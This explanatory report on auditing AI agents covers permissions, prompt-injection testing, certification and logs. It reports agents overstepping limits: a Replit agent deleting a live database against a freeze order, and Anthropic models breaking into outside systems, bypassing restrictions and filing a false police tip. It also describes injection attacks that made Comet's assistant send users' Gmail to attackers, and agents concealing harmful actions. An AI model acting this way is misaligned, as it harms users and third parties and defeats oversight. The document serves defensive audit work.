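Zealynx, an audit firm, says that most companies audit the MCP servers in their live systems individually rather than as a set. This is the firm's own observation, and it sells audits, but the claim is plausible because companies usually add connections one at a time. Each new connection can change the risk of the tools already in place, so a proper approval includes reviewing those tools again.

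### Incidents in which permissions decided the damage

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes and runs code for its users, deleted a live database. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,196 companies, and that the user had explicitly told the agent to freeze all changes. No attacker was involved. The agent could still delete the data because the freeze was only an instruction to the model and did not change the agent's permissions.

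Adversa AI, which sells AI security, classifies this incident as tool misuse, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate "rogue agents", a category that includes misalignment and concealment. The second classification raises the question of why the model ignored the instruction. That is a fair question, but the shop's auditor can prevent a repeat without answering it, because an agent without permission to delete live data could not have caused this loss, whatever went wrong in the model.

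A June 2025 case involved the MCP server of Asana, which makes project-management software. According to Zealynx, the server's tools had excessive privileges, and a single connection could read more than one customer's data. Asana narrowed the access on its server. Zealynx argues that the software running the agents should also have enforced its own limits for each customer instead of trusting the server.

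This fault would have been harder for a deployer to find than Replit's. A company that connected its agent to Asana could have reviewed its own settings and seen nothing wrong, because the excessive access was on the supplier's side. An auditor with test accounts at two customers could have tried to read one customer's data through the other's connection, if the audit covered the server and Asana permitted the test.

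## Testing for prompt injection

An injection test estimates how easily hostile text can get an agent to act against its operator's wishes. The permission review shows how much a hijacked refund agent could cost the shop, but not how hard the agent is to hijack.

An auditor has to test for both direct and indirect injection. To test for direct injection, the auditor only has to type into the shop's chat window, as a customer would. An indirect injection might be in a product review or the notes field of an order, and it may harm the user whose request the agent is handling without that user noticing. To test for it, the auditor has to plant text in every source that strangers can write to, so the scope statement has to include a complete list of data sources.

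### Why models still mix up data and instructions

Models don't reliably separate instructions from data. Developers try to make up for this by labelling the parts of the input and training the model to prioritize the operator's instructions, but following those labels is a learned behavior that no code enforces.

The work itself also makes separation hard. A refund agent acts on requests in customers' messages, so it can't ignore every request and has to judge which ones the shop would want it to grant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) uses test scenarios built around harmful actions that resemble the agent's ordinary task. In one, an agent that sorts email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, which is normally part of its job, but in this case the user misses the deadline as a result.

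### How auditors run the test

The tester sets up the agent with the prompt, tools and permissions in the scope statement and runs a set of prepared scenarios against it. Each scenario combines an ordinary task, some hostile text and an action the attacker wants the agent to take. For the refund agent, the task might be to answer a question about delivery times, and the attacker might want it to send an email containing another customer's address. The attack succeeds if the agent sends that email.

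Human testers then try attacks that the library doesn't include. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, describes a typical test as a mix of automated scenarios and manual testing for failures that a script would miss.

Software can score many attempts by comparing the agent's tool calls with the forbidden action. Scoring what the agent tells the user is harder. Dziemian and colleagues had an AI judge rate the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on each criterion and set the threshold at 7. They based that number on earlier competitions and did not tune it to their own data, so a different threshold could have produced somewhat different rates.

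The tester reports the attack success rate, the company repairs what it can, and the tester tries the attacks again. An attack that worked once may fail the next time even if nobody has changed anything. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so one failed retest is weak evidence of a repair. The company may also have blocked the exact wording of the attack without fixing the weakness behind it. A useful report includes the number of repeats and whether the tester tried other wordings.

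### What AIUC-1 requires, and the 5,000 scenarios

Two requirements in the July 2026 release of AIUC's standard cover most prompt injection testing. B001 calls for a programme that tests against hostile inputs and prompt injection, based on a taxonomy of threats. The company should test at least quarterly, restrict access to the test records and have a process for acting on the findings. B001 has "third-party" in its title, but none of its controls mentions an outside assessor. D004, which requires the quarterly test of tool calls, also calls for qualified third-party assessors and records of their independence. In practice AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which raises a question about independence, as do the auditors' other conflicts of interest.

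Neither requirement specifies how many scenarios to test, how many times to attempt each one, or a maximum attack success rate. B001 lists structured red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, only as an example. Two certified agents may therefore have faced very different tests. Mindgard also found no published procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test.

The figure of "more than 5,000" scenarios comes from descriptions of the certification process and does not appear in either requirement. ElevenLabs reports that its voice agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. UiPath, which sells office automation software, reports more than 2,000 for three of its products. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, mentions several thousand scenarios over two rounds for Cursor's coding agents. Some variation is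 reasonable, since an agent that can't write code doesn't need tests for insecure code. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, confirms that the requirements depend on the agent's capabilities.

The number of tests mainly measures breadth. The total includes tests for invented facts and harmful advice as well as prompt injection, and ElevenLabs doesn't break down its 5,835 tests by category. Mindgard adds that one category can hold many versions of the same attack, so 5,000 scenarios can involve fewer than 5,000 techniques. Readers also can't tell from the number whether anyone devised new attacks for the agent, how often they tried each one, or how many succeeded. A shop would learn more from the results of 200 scenarios that match its own tools.

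Limebear writes that certification produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, and Cursor offers detailed results through its trust portal. None of the three companies' announcements gives an attack success rate, so a buyer has to ask for the full report. The buyer should also check when the tests took place. Schellman writes that AIUC helps the client find and close gaps before the technical tests begin, so the results are for an agent that its vendor has prepared for the test.

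### From AgentDojo to attackers who adapt

Much of the early evidence on injection came from AgentDojo, a free testing framework that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent comes across data that contains an attack while working on a user's task.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the most resistant models on the framework at the time. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks against that model, and the strongest of these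 succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

Both tests used the same model, and only the attackers' effort differed. Developers can train a model or write filters against a published set of attacks, which improves the model's score even if it remains weak against new ones. Real attackers look for weaknesses in the specific agent they are targeting. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with reported attack success rates of 0% until researchers adapted their attacks to them. A fixed library of attacks is still useful for comparing versions of an agent and for catching old weaknesses that return, but the success rate it measures is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

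No single benchmark has replaced AgentDojo. CAISI fixed bugs in its scenarios, added tests for running malicious programs, mass data theft and phishing, and published the result. Since then, the most informative evidence has come from competitions in which people attack recent models for prize money, and from benchmarks built from their successful attacks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a benchmark that automates some of this process by having attacking and defending programs face each other for up to ten rounds. Competitors develop their programs on ten scenarios and are scored on 21 others. In a baseline run on a small open model, the attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and never in three others, so an average over such a set depends heavily on which scenarios its designers chose.

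### What two large competitions found

The security company Gray Swan hosted both main competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Dziemian and colleagues cover the second, which tested only indirect injection.

| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
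|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count towards the rates |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What counts as a success | The agent violates its policy | The agent takes the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also conceals it |
| Reported rate | 12.7% of sessions | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

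Participants successfully attacked every model in both competitions at least once. In the first, indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (36.8% versus 4.2%). Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it is a strong reason to reject a test that attacked the agent only through the chat window.

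In the second competition, the share of attacks that succeeded varied widely between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help companies choose a model for their agents.

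There are several reasons to interpret these rates cautiously. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of them, though a deployer might leave it on. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, but participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, unlike most real attackers. However, they couldn't continue the attack after the agent's first response.

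The table's success rates for the two competitions are calculated differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that agents became several times safer. The first paper divides successes by sessions, and a session can include several attempts. Dividing by attempts instead gives about 3.4%, close to the second competition's overall rate of 3.2%. The second competition's rate would also be much higher, at 12.8%, if it counted only the roughly 68,000 attempts that participants submitted for judging.

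An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in only about half of those did its final response also meet the success criteria, which included concealment. Concealment is worth measuring because a user who sees nothing wrong won't report the problem. But a shop whose agent is tricked into issuing a refund loses the money whether or not the agent reports it, so the 16% figure is more relevant to the shop.

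### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. In CAISI's tests of five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts don't fit the formula exactly. With a 57% chance per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, but CAISI's average after 25 attempts was 80%. That average combined attacks that usually worked with others that rarely did.

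CAISI recommends looking at each attack goal separately. Its five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An agent that often steals the files but rarely sends the email could have the same average attack success rate as one that does the opposite, even though it is far more dangerous.

The second competition shows that a success rate per attempt can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The number of weaknesses a tester finds therefore depends partly on how many hours the client pays for.

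If an agent's attack success rate is 0.5%, someone who sends it 200 hostile emails can expect about one success, provided the rate from the test holds for that agent. The share of all emails that hijack the agent will be lower, because most emails contain no attack. Sending 200 emails costs almost nothing, but a limit on messages from one sender, or an alert after several suspicious ones, can reduce the risk without any change to the model.

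### When the library finds nothing and a person gets through

Suppose the refund agent resists all 2,000 attack scenarios in a test library. A human tester then attacks it for three days, and on the 140th attempt the agent emails one customer's order history to someone else. The shop wants to know whether its agent passed.

The auditor should report the two results separately. Combining them as one success in 2,140 attempts, or less than 0.05%, would be accurate but badly misleading, because a real attacker would behave like the human tester and not like the library. The account of the human test should give the time and number of attempts, what the tester knew about the agent, what the agent did, whether the attack worked again, and whether the shop noticed. AIUC-1 has a separate requirement, B002, for detecting hostile input and raising alerts, and a tester who spends three days on one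 agent gives the shop plenty of chances to do both.

The competition results suggest that a sufficiently patient person can probably make any agent fail, so an audit that failed every agent after a single successful injection might pass none. The acceptance criteria can instead take account of what the attacker achieved. If the tester had obtained only an undeserved refund within the 100-dollar limit, the auditor could reasonably pass the agent and list the weakness as a residual risk. But an agent that can be made to send one customer's data to another should fail that criterion until the shop restricts the email tool to the address on the order, which software outside the model can enforce. The retest can then check whether the email tool refuses every other address, and its result won't depend on how the attacker words the message.

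To act on the finding, the shop needs to know where the hostile text entered, which tools the agent used and what data left the system. It doesn't need the text of the attack, which the auditor can store under restricted access, as B001 recommends for sensitive test material.

An accurate conclusion would be that the agent resisted 2,000 known scenarios and that one tester, with a stated level of access, got through in three days. "The agent is resistant to prompt injection" would be wrong, and it would claim too much even if the tester had found nothing, since a clean result covers only the attacks that somebody tried. The vendor will probably add the successful attack to its library, and the agent will probably resist it next quarter. That would justify keeping the library up to date, but not leaving out the human tester.

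## Checking the logs

An agent's logs show what it did for real customers during the year, which injection tests don't cover because they only measure its response to a tester's attacks. Auditors use the logs as evidence that controls worked throughout the period under review, and investigators use them to reconstruct incidents.

An auditor can see from the payment system's settings that the refund agent's 100-dollar limit is in place on the day of the check, but not whether somebody switched it off in March. If the log shows a request for 140 dollars on 12 March, followed by a refusal, the auditor knows that the limit worked that day. The log therefore has to record refusals as well as successful calls. The shop also needs the log after an incident. If a customer complains that a stranger received her address, the shop has to find the message that misled the agent, the tool calls that followed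 and every other customer whose order the agent opened.

### What an execution record should hold

An execution record is a log of what an agent received, which tools it called, with what permissions, and what resulted. AIUC lists its contents in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. For the broken kettle, with invented details, the record would hold:

- the inputs and outputs, which are the customer's email and the agent's reply
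- the content the agent retrieved, here the order and the returns policy
- each tool call with its parameters and result, such as a request to refund 38 dollars and the payment system's confirmation
- the identity and permissions the agent used
- the result of each automatic check, for example that 38 dollars was below the limit and matched the order
- any human approval, override or exception
- the action that followed and its consequences

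A draft requirement from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies against its own security framework, would also require logs to record the time, the origin of the request and the model version. The version is easy to leave out and hard to recover later, and the shop needs it after a provider updates its model to tell which refunds the old model granted. But the requirement covers only the model's inputs and outputs, so a log that met it might show the model requesting a refund without showing whether the payment system paid.

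AIUC-1 covers records of tool calls in D003.3 and logging in general in E015. E015 is mandatory for every agent and comes up for review every 12 months, according to *Log model activity*, myctrl.tools' copy of the requirement from April 2026. Companies should log enough activity to support investigations, and store the logs with suitable retention periods and access controls. E015 sets no minimum retention period, and it lists inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata only as examples of what to log. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or a few sample entries. A screenshot of the code or settings shows what the software is supposed to record, so the auditor has to read the entries from a given month to find out what it recorded then.

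Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but no company has to comply yet. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, as Ghanem and Al-Bander report in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. A refund agent would probably fall outside both categories.

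### Completeness, integrity and coverage

A log is complete if every action has an entry. The auditor can't establish this from the log alone and has to compare it with records that the agent doesn't write. If the payment system shows 412 refunds from the agent's account in May and the log shows 409, three refunds are missing from the log. The auditor can check emails against the mail server's records in the same way. Lookups are what an investigator most needs to see after a data leak, but they are harder to check because they change nothing, so only the database's own access log can confirm them.

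Entries can also disappear later. Drupal's *ai logging*, the documentation for a logging module in a web-publishing system, says that the module deletes the oldest entries once they pass a set age or the log exceeds a set number of entries. A busy week could delete the previous week's entries. UiPath lets customers view entries in its AI audit log for 60 days, so an auditor who visits once a year and relies on that view would see about a sixth of the year.

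A log's integrity depends on who could have altered it without anyone noticing. This matters most in a dispute. For example, if the shop and the vendor disagree about who should pay for a bad refund, and the vendor stores the log, the vendor has a reason to change it. Restricting access helps, but somebody always administers the machine. According to Splunk's *audit log*, the documentation for one logging product, an administrator with full control of the host can delete, rewrite or replay events. The documentation suggests forwarding the events elsewhere.

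Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest party whose tampering an auditor could still detect. They also grade the auditor's independence on separate scales.

| Grade | Type of record | Tampering an auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account, such as a monthly summary it writes | None |
| 1 | Ordinary logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed entries, with fingerprints that an outsider has witnessed | Also later changes by the operator, host or provider |
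| 3 | Entries produced in hardware that proves which code ran | Also entries that the provider made up from the start |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. Changing a single character of an entry changes its fingerprint, so if a vendor rewrites an entry, the new fingerprint won't match the copy the outsider holds. Even grade 3 proves only which program ran, not that the program behaved well, and it fails if someone compromises the hardware.

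An audit's evidence gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least grade 1 for low-risk systems, 2 for high-risk ones and 3 for safety-critical ones, but they treat these minimums as placeholders until someone measures how well the grades predict detection. For a shop whose vendor keeps the logs, grade 2 seems worth asking for because it would settle most arguments about whether someone edited an entry later, and it doesn't need special hardware.

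Neither set of rules requires that much. Article 12 requires logs but not protection against undetected changes, and AIUC-1 makes such protection optional (E015.3). A company can satisfy both with grade 1 evidence. The auditor should at least list everyone who can edit or delete entries. Where fingerprints exist, the auditor can recalculate a sample and compare them with the outsider's copies.

Coverage concerns what a record is about, and an authentic record can still mislead about this. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a program that reads a web page but stops when it reaches a size limit. The fingerprint of the shortened response is correct, and the program can sign it and have it witnessed, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. A company that checks public web addresses had this problem and had to exclude 82 addresses from a register of 3,413 because its readings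 of them might have been partial. Of those readings, 74 had stopped at exactly the limit of 8,388,608 bytes.

The shop could have the same problem if its log kept only the first 2,000 characters of each email. Every email would have an unaltered entry, but an instruction near the end of a long message would be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. If a record doesn't state this, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. The auditor can also compare some of the longest entries with the original messages and ask which agents write to the log. A fraud-checking agent from another supplier might appear there only as the word "approved".

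### Whether to rely on the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. According to AIUC's summary, the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation names chain-of-thought logging as enhanced documentation for generative AI, and elsewhere refers to tracing an agent's full reasoning path and recording its reasoning at each autonomous decision. These records are meant to help people explain and oversee the agent's decisions. Pillar Security, a company that sells AI security, argues in *Insufficient AI and Agent Interaction Logging* that if the log shows that an agent called a sensitive tool but not its reasoning, an investigator can't reconstruct why it did so.

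AIUC replies that the written reasoning may not be what produced the action, a point that also appears in an annex to the consultation. A sensible-looking explanation could give an auditor false confidence in a decision that the model reached some other way. AIUC asks the Board to rely on execution records instead and to treat the model's summaries of its reasoning as unverified explanations. It doesn't object to keeping the summaries as a supplement, and much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust them.

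AIUC is right about their value as evidence. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning that the customer attached a photo of the broken kettle. The record of the email shows whether there was a photo. Storing the reasoning securely would prove only that the model wrote the sentence. The sentence is still a useful lead, since a claim about a photo that doesn't exist shows the auditor where to look. Auditors can't fully answer Pillar Security's question from execution records. The records show what the agent had read before it acted, which may suggest a cause. The auditor can test that explanation by running the case several times with and without the suspicious text.

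### When nobody reads the log

Problems recorded in a complete, unaltered log go undetected until a person or a program examines it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions the company's models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

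Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model was working on a test in which it made up and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic had a transcript and the website had the tip, but the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

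Anthropic found most of these cases in a review of transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the review started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later moved to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Starting with the riskiest transcripts was reasonable, but it delayed the review of an apparently harmless test. The review was still unfinished in October, and Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably.

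A search also finds only what is in the logs it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three break-ins to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious. As Rijo points out, the October report doesn't state how many transcripts Anthropic reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred, so readers can't tell how rare it was.

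These incidents occurred in a developer's own tests and internal work, and a small shop has far fewer logs to read. But if a hijacked refund agent paid out its daily maximum of 5,000 dollars for 81 days, the shop would lose 405,000 dollars.

The auditor should ask who receives alerts, how quickly they respond and what they did about the last few. The auditor can also trigger a harmless alert and time the response, for instance by making 21 test refunds in an hour when the threshold is 20. AIUC wants monitoring to evaluate the sequence of an agent's actions as well as its final outputs. For example, an agent that opens 200 orders before answering one question about a kettle deserves attention even if the answer is correct.

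Companies can also check an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than reviewing an email the next morning, when nobody can reliably take it back. Later review is still needed to find patterns that no single call reveals. Anthropic reports that its new tooling blocked every case in the October report, but that is a test on known cases, so it has the same weakness as a fixed library of attacks.

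### The costs of fuller logs

A fuller log is also more valuable to thieves. Customers' emails contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, and tool call parameters may include passwords or access tokens. Because the log gathers text from every source the agent reads, a thief might learn more from it than from the order database. AIUC warns that storing verbatim reasoning creates risks to privacy, security and trade secrets. It also mentions legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. A company could put that privilege at risk if its agent copied legal advice into a widely accessible log.

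Masking sensitive data reduces these risks but can remove what an investigator needs. HITRUST's draft calls for both the exact input and sanitised logs, and a company may find it hard to provide both. If the shop masks every email address, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent wrote to the customer or to a stranger. Replacing each address with a consistent code would preserve that information, and only a few employees would need the key. Passwords and tokens are easier to mask because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used, but not the credential itself.

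Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. The January break-in wasn't discovered until August, so a company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of it. But keeping every customer's emails for a year exposes more people if the log leaks, and may conflict with privacy law. If the log is stored so that nobody can alter an entry, the shop also can't delete one when a customer asks. The shop could delete the emails after a few months and keep the tool calls, amounts and fingerprints for longer. It could still show that the agent refunded 38 dollars after reading a particular email, but not what the email said.

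## How an agent audit differs from a penetration test

An auditor who attacks an agent, reviews its permissions and reads its logs does some of a penetration tester's work, but must also gather other evidence. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides security assessment into testing, examination and interviewing. A penetration test is one form of testing, while an audit usually needs all three methods, because an attack can't show whether a company reviewed its employees' access rights last quarter.

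Penetration testers have long-established rules for running a test, while agent auditors are still working theirs out. Many of the penetration testers' rules also work for agents, but some assume that an attack either works or doesn't, and that a repaired weakness stays repaired.

### The norms of penetration testing

A penetration test starts with a planning phase, when the client's management approves the goals and signs the rules of engagement. NIST (2008) describes these rules as guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before testing starts. The rules authorise acts that company policy would normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. They also name the testers, the permitted targets and hours, the systems that nobody may touch, and the conditions for stopping. The testers then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, often using the access they gain to look for more.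 They log each step, and their final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out a scheme for financial firms that follows a similar sequence under a regulator's supervision. One provider studies the attackers a firm is likely to face, and a penetration testing provider carries out the attack. The closing phase includes repairs and a debriefing.

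| Norm | Conventional practice | Fit with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | The client signs, and usually so do the owners of any other networks involved | Harder, because an agent can reach many outside services |
| Rules of engagement | Lists of permitted and forbidden targets and actions | Good, but the agent may ignore them |
| Fixed period | Agreed dates, with no upgrades during the test | Good if the model stays the same |
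| Severity rating | A risk rating for each weakness | Depends on the connected tools |
| Confidential report | Nondisclosure agreement and secure storage | Good for the client, poor for buyers |
| Repair | A patch, or a change to the design or process | Often no patch exists |
| Retest | An exact repeat of the original test | A single repeat proves little |

### What carries over

Much of an agentic system is ordinary software, and ordinary testing finds many of its faults. In the deployments that SRLabs' *AI Security* describes, the easiest way in was a familiar weakness, such as an account with too many rights. SRLabs, which sells such tests, therefore checks configuration and identity before it attacks the model.

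Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report similar experience from tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on two products they do not name. One helps programmers fix bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the other lets users build and publish their own agents. The testers ran their own commands on the machine hosting each product and found that neither machine was properly isolated from internal systems. In the test of the bug-fixing product, they could reach stored copies of code from other projects.

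A penetration test can also show whether the client's security staff notice an attack. Monitoring in the IBM tests did not flag the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. The testers interviewed the developers afterwards and learned that the GitHub product's team had assumed users who assigned the agent a bug consented to everything it did. Only an interview could have revealed that assumption, although the attack showed its consequences.

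### Consent and live side effects

If part of the client's system runs on another company's network, that company usually has to consent to the test in writing. The refund agent depends on a model provider, a cloud host and a payment company. The Frontier Model Forum also counts merchants among the outside parties that agents deal with. A browsing agent may also open a website whose owner does not know about the test.

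Asking every website owner for permission would be impractical, but testers often don't need to. They can put the hostile text on their own page and give the agent test accounts, so that the agent uses outside services only in ordinary ways. They do need consent if the attack is meant to make the agent damage or break into someone else's service.

The model provider is harder to leave out, because every hostile message passes through its servers. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a test over another company's network may look malicious to that company's staff, violate its policies or be blocked by filters that neither the tester nor the client knows about. The same could happen with a model provider. If its filter stops half the attacks, the shop gets a good result that depends partly on a control the provider can change at any time.

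A penetration tester chooses each command and can avoid forbidden systems. In an agent test, the tester supplies text and the agent chooses which systems to contact, so listing forbidden systems in the contract does not restrain the agent. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. So the client also has to block connections to the forbidden systems.

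Even experienced testers can't eliminate the risk of damage, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend testing duplicates of live systems where possible. The GitHub product's testers worked on a copy in an isolated environment. Testers already have to remove the tools and files they install. After an agent test, they also need to remove any hostile text they left in an order's notes or the agent's memory, because it could mislead the agent weeks later.

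Testing during an upgrade makes results hard to interpret. A model provider may release an update halfway through a two-week test without telling anyone, in which case the testers will have examined two different agents. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that a yearly penetration test may be enough, given the cost and risk, whereas AIUC-1 requires agent tests every quarter.

### Severity ratings and repairs

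Security teams often rate weaknesses with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and a public US database lists scores for known flaws. A shop can look up the score for a flaw in its database software and get a reasonable idea of the danger. A vendor's rating for a prompt injection applies less well from one shop to another, because the possible damage depends on the tools each shop has connected to its agent.

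OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system that adds agent-specific factors to CVSS. It had reached version 0.8 by March 2026, according to *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*. Whatever scale testers use, they should state which tools and permissions the rating assumes and who can deliver the attack. Anyone who could report a bug to a project using the GitHub product could attack it, though the project's owner had to set the agent to work first.

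Weaknesses in agents are harder to repair because many have no patch. Eykholt and colleagues distinguish these from patchable flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Some of its flaws were programming errors that developers could correct. But the assistant typically has all the rights of the person who runs it, so an attacker who hijacks it may get them too. The user can reduce that risk by granting fewer rights, but this makes the assistant less useful. Penetration testers already recommend changes to design and process as well as patches, so this norm needs less revision than the lack of patches suggests.

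### An attack that works in 3 of 100 runs

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent the same hostile message 100 times, each time in a new conversation. In three of those conversations, the agent refunds $100 for an order that the customer never returned. AIUC-1 sets no maximum attack success rate, so the parties have to decide how to judge such a result, preferably before the test.

In a conventional penetration test, one successful attack is enough to confirm a weakness. An attack that succeeds against an agent only 3% of the time is also a finding, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

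The rating should depend on what a successful attack achieves and how hard it is for the attacker to try again. Here each message earns an average of 3 dollars, and the attacker would need to send about 1,700 messages a day to use up the shop's limit of 50 refunds. The shop would probably notice, so a medium rating seems fair. An attack that disclosed another customer's data at the same rate should be rated high. A low success rate justifies a lower rating only if something makes repeated attempts difficult. The report should also give the counts, since three successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

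Scarfone and colleagues say a retest must be a "mirror copy" of the original test to verify a repair. One repeat is far too few for this attack. Even without a repair, 20 repeats would all fail 54% of the time, and 100 would all fail 5% of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate was below 1%, but only for that message and that version of the agent.

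If the vendor has changed the prompt or added a filter, the accurate status is "reduced", reported with the counts before and after the change and the results for other wordings. If the shop instead has the payment system refuse a refund until the warehouse records the return, the tester can check that rule directly and then mark this attack "fixed". However, customers with broken kettles will wait longer for their money.

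The number of repeats also matters when a test finds nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code's auto mode uses an automated check to approve or block the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode. According to a passage Willison quotes, the test used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

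That is good evidence of a low average rate on those scenarios, probably below 0.5%. It is much weaker evidence about any single scenario, because each had only ten runs, and an attack that works 3% of the time has a 74% chance of failing all ten. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack from outside the test set. Versions of it worked in three or four of five runs. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as "Informative", so even a working attack may not count as a finding in the developer's records.

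### A published test of a named agent

Detailed public accounts of outside tests on named agents are rare. One exception is Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Perplexity hired the security firm to test the AI features of Comet, its web browser, before launch. Comet's assistant can read the page a user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. The audit took place in April 2025, and Trail of Bits published its account ten months later.

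The testers began with a threat model, which maps what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They divided the system into the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the conversations with the assistant. The assistant's tools move data between the two, which suggested that an attacker could use these tools to take private data from websites where the user was logged in.

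The testers then found four prompt injection techniques and built five working attacks from them. In each attack, when a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. One attack stopped working when the testers corrected some typing errors in it, so a retest using the corrected version would have suggested that the weakness was gone.

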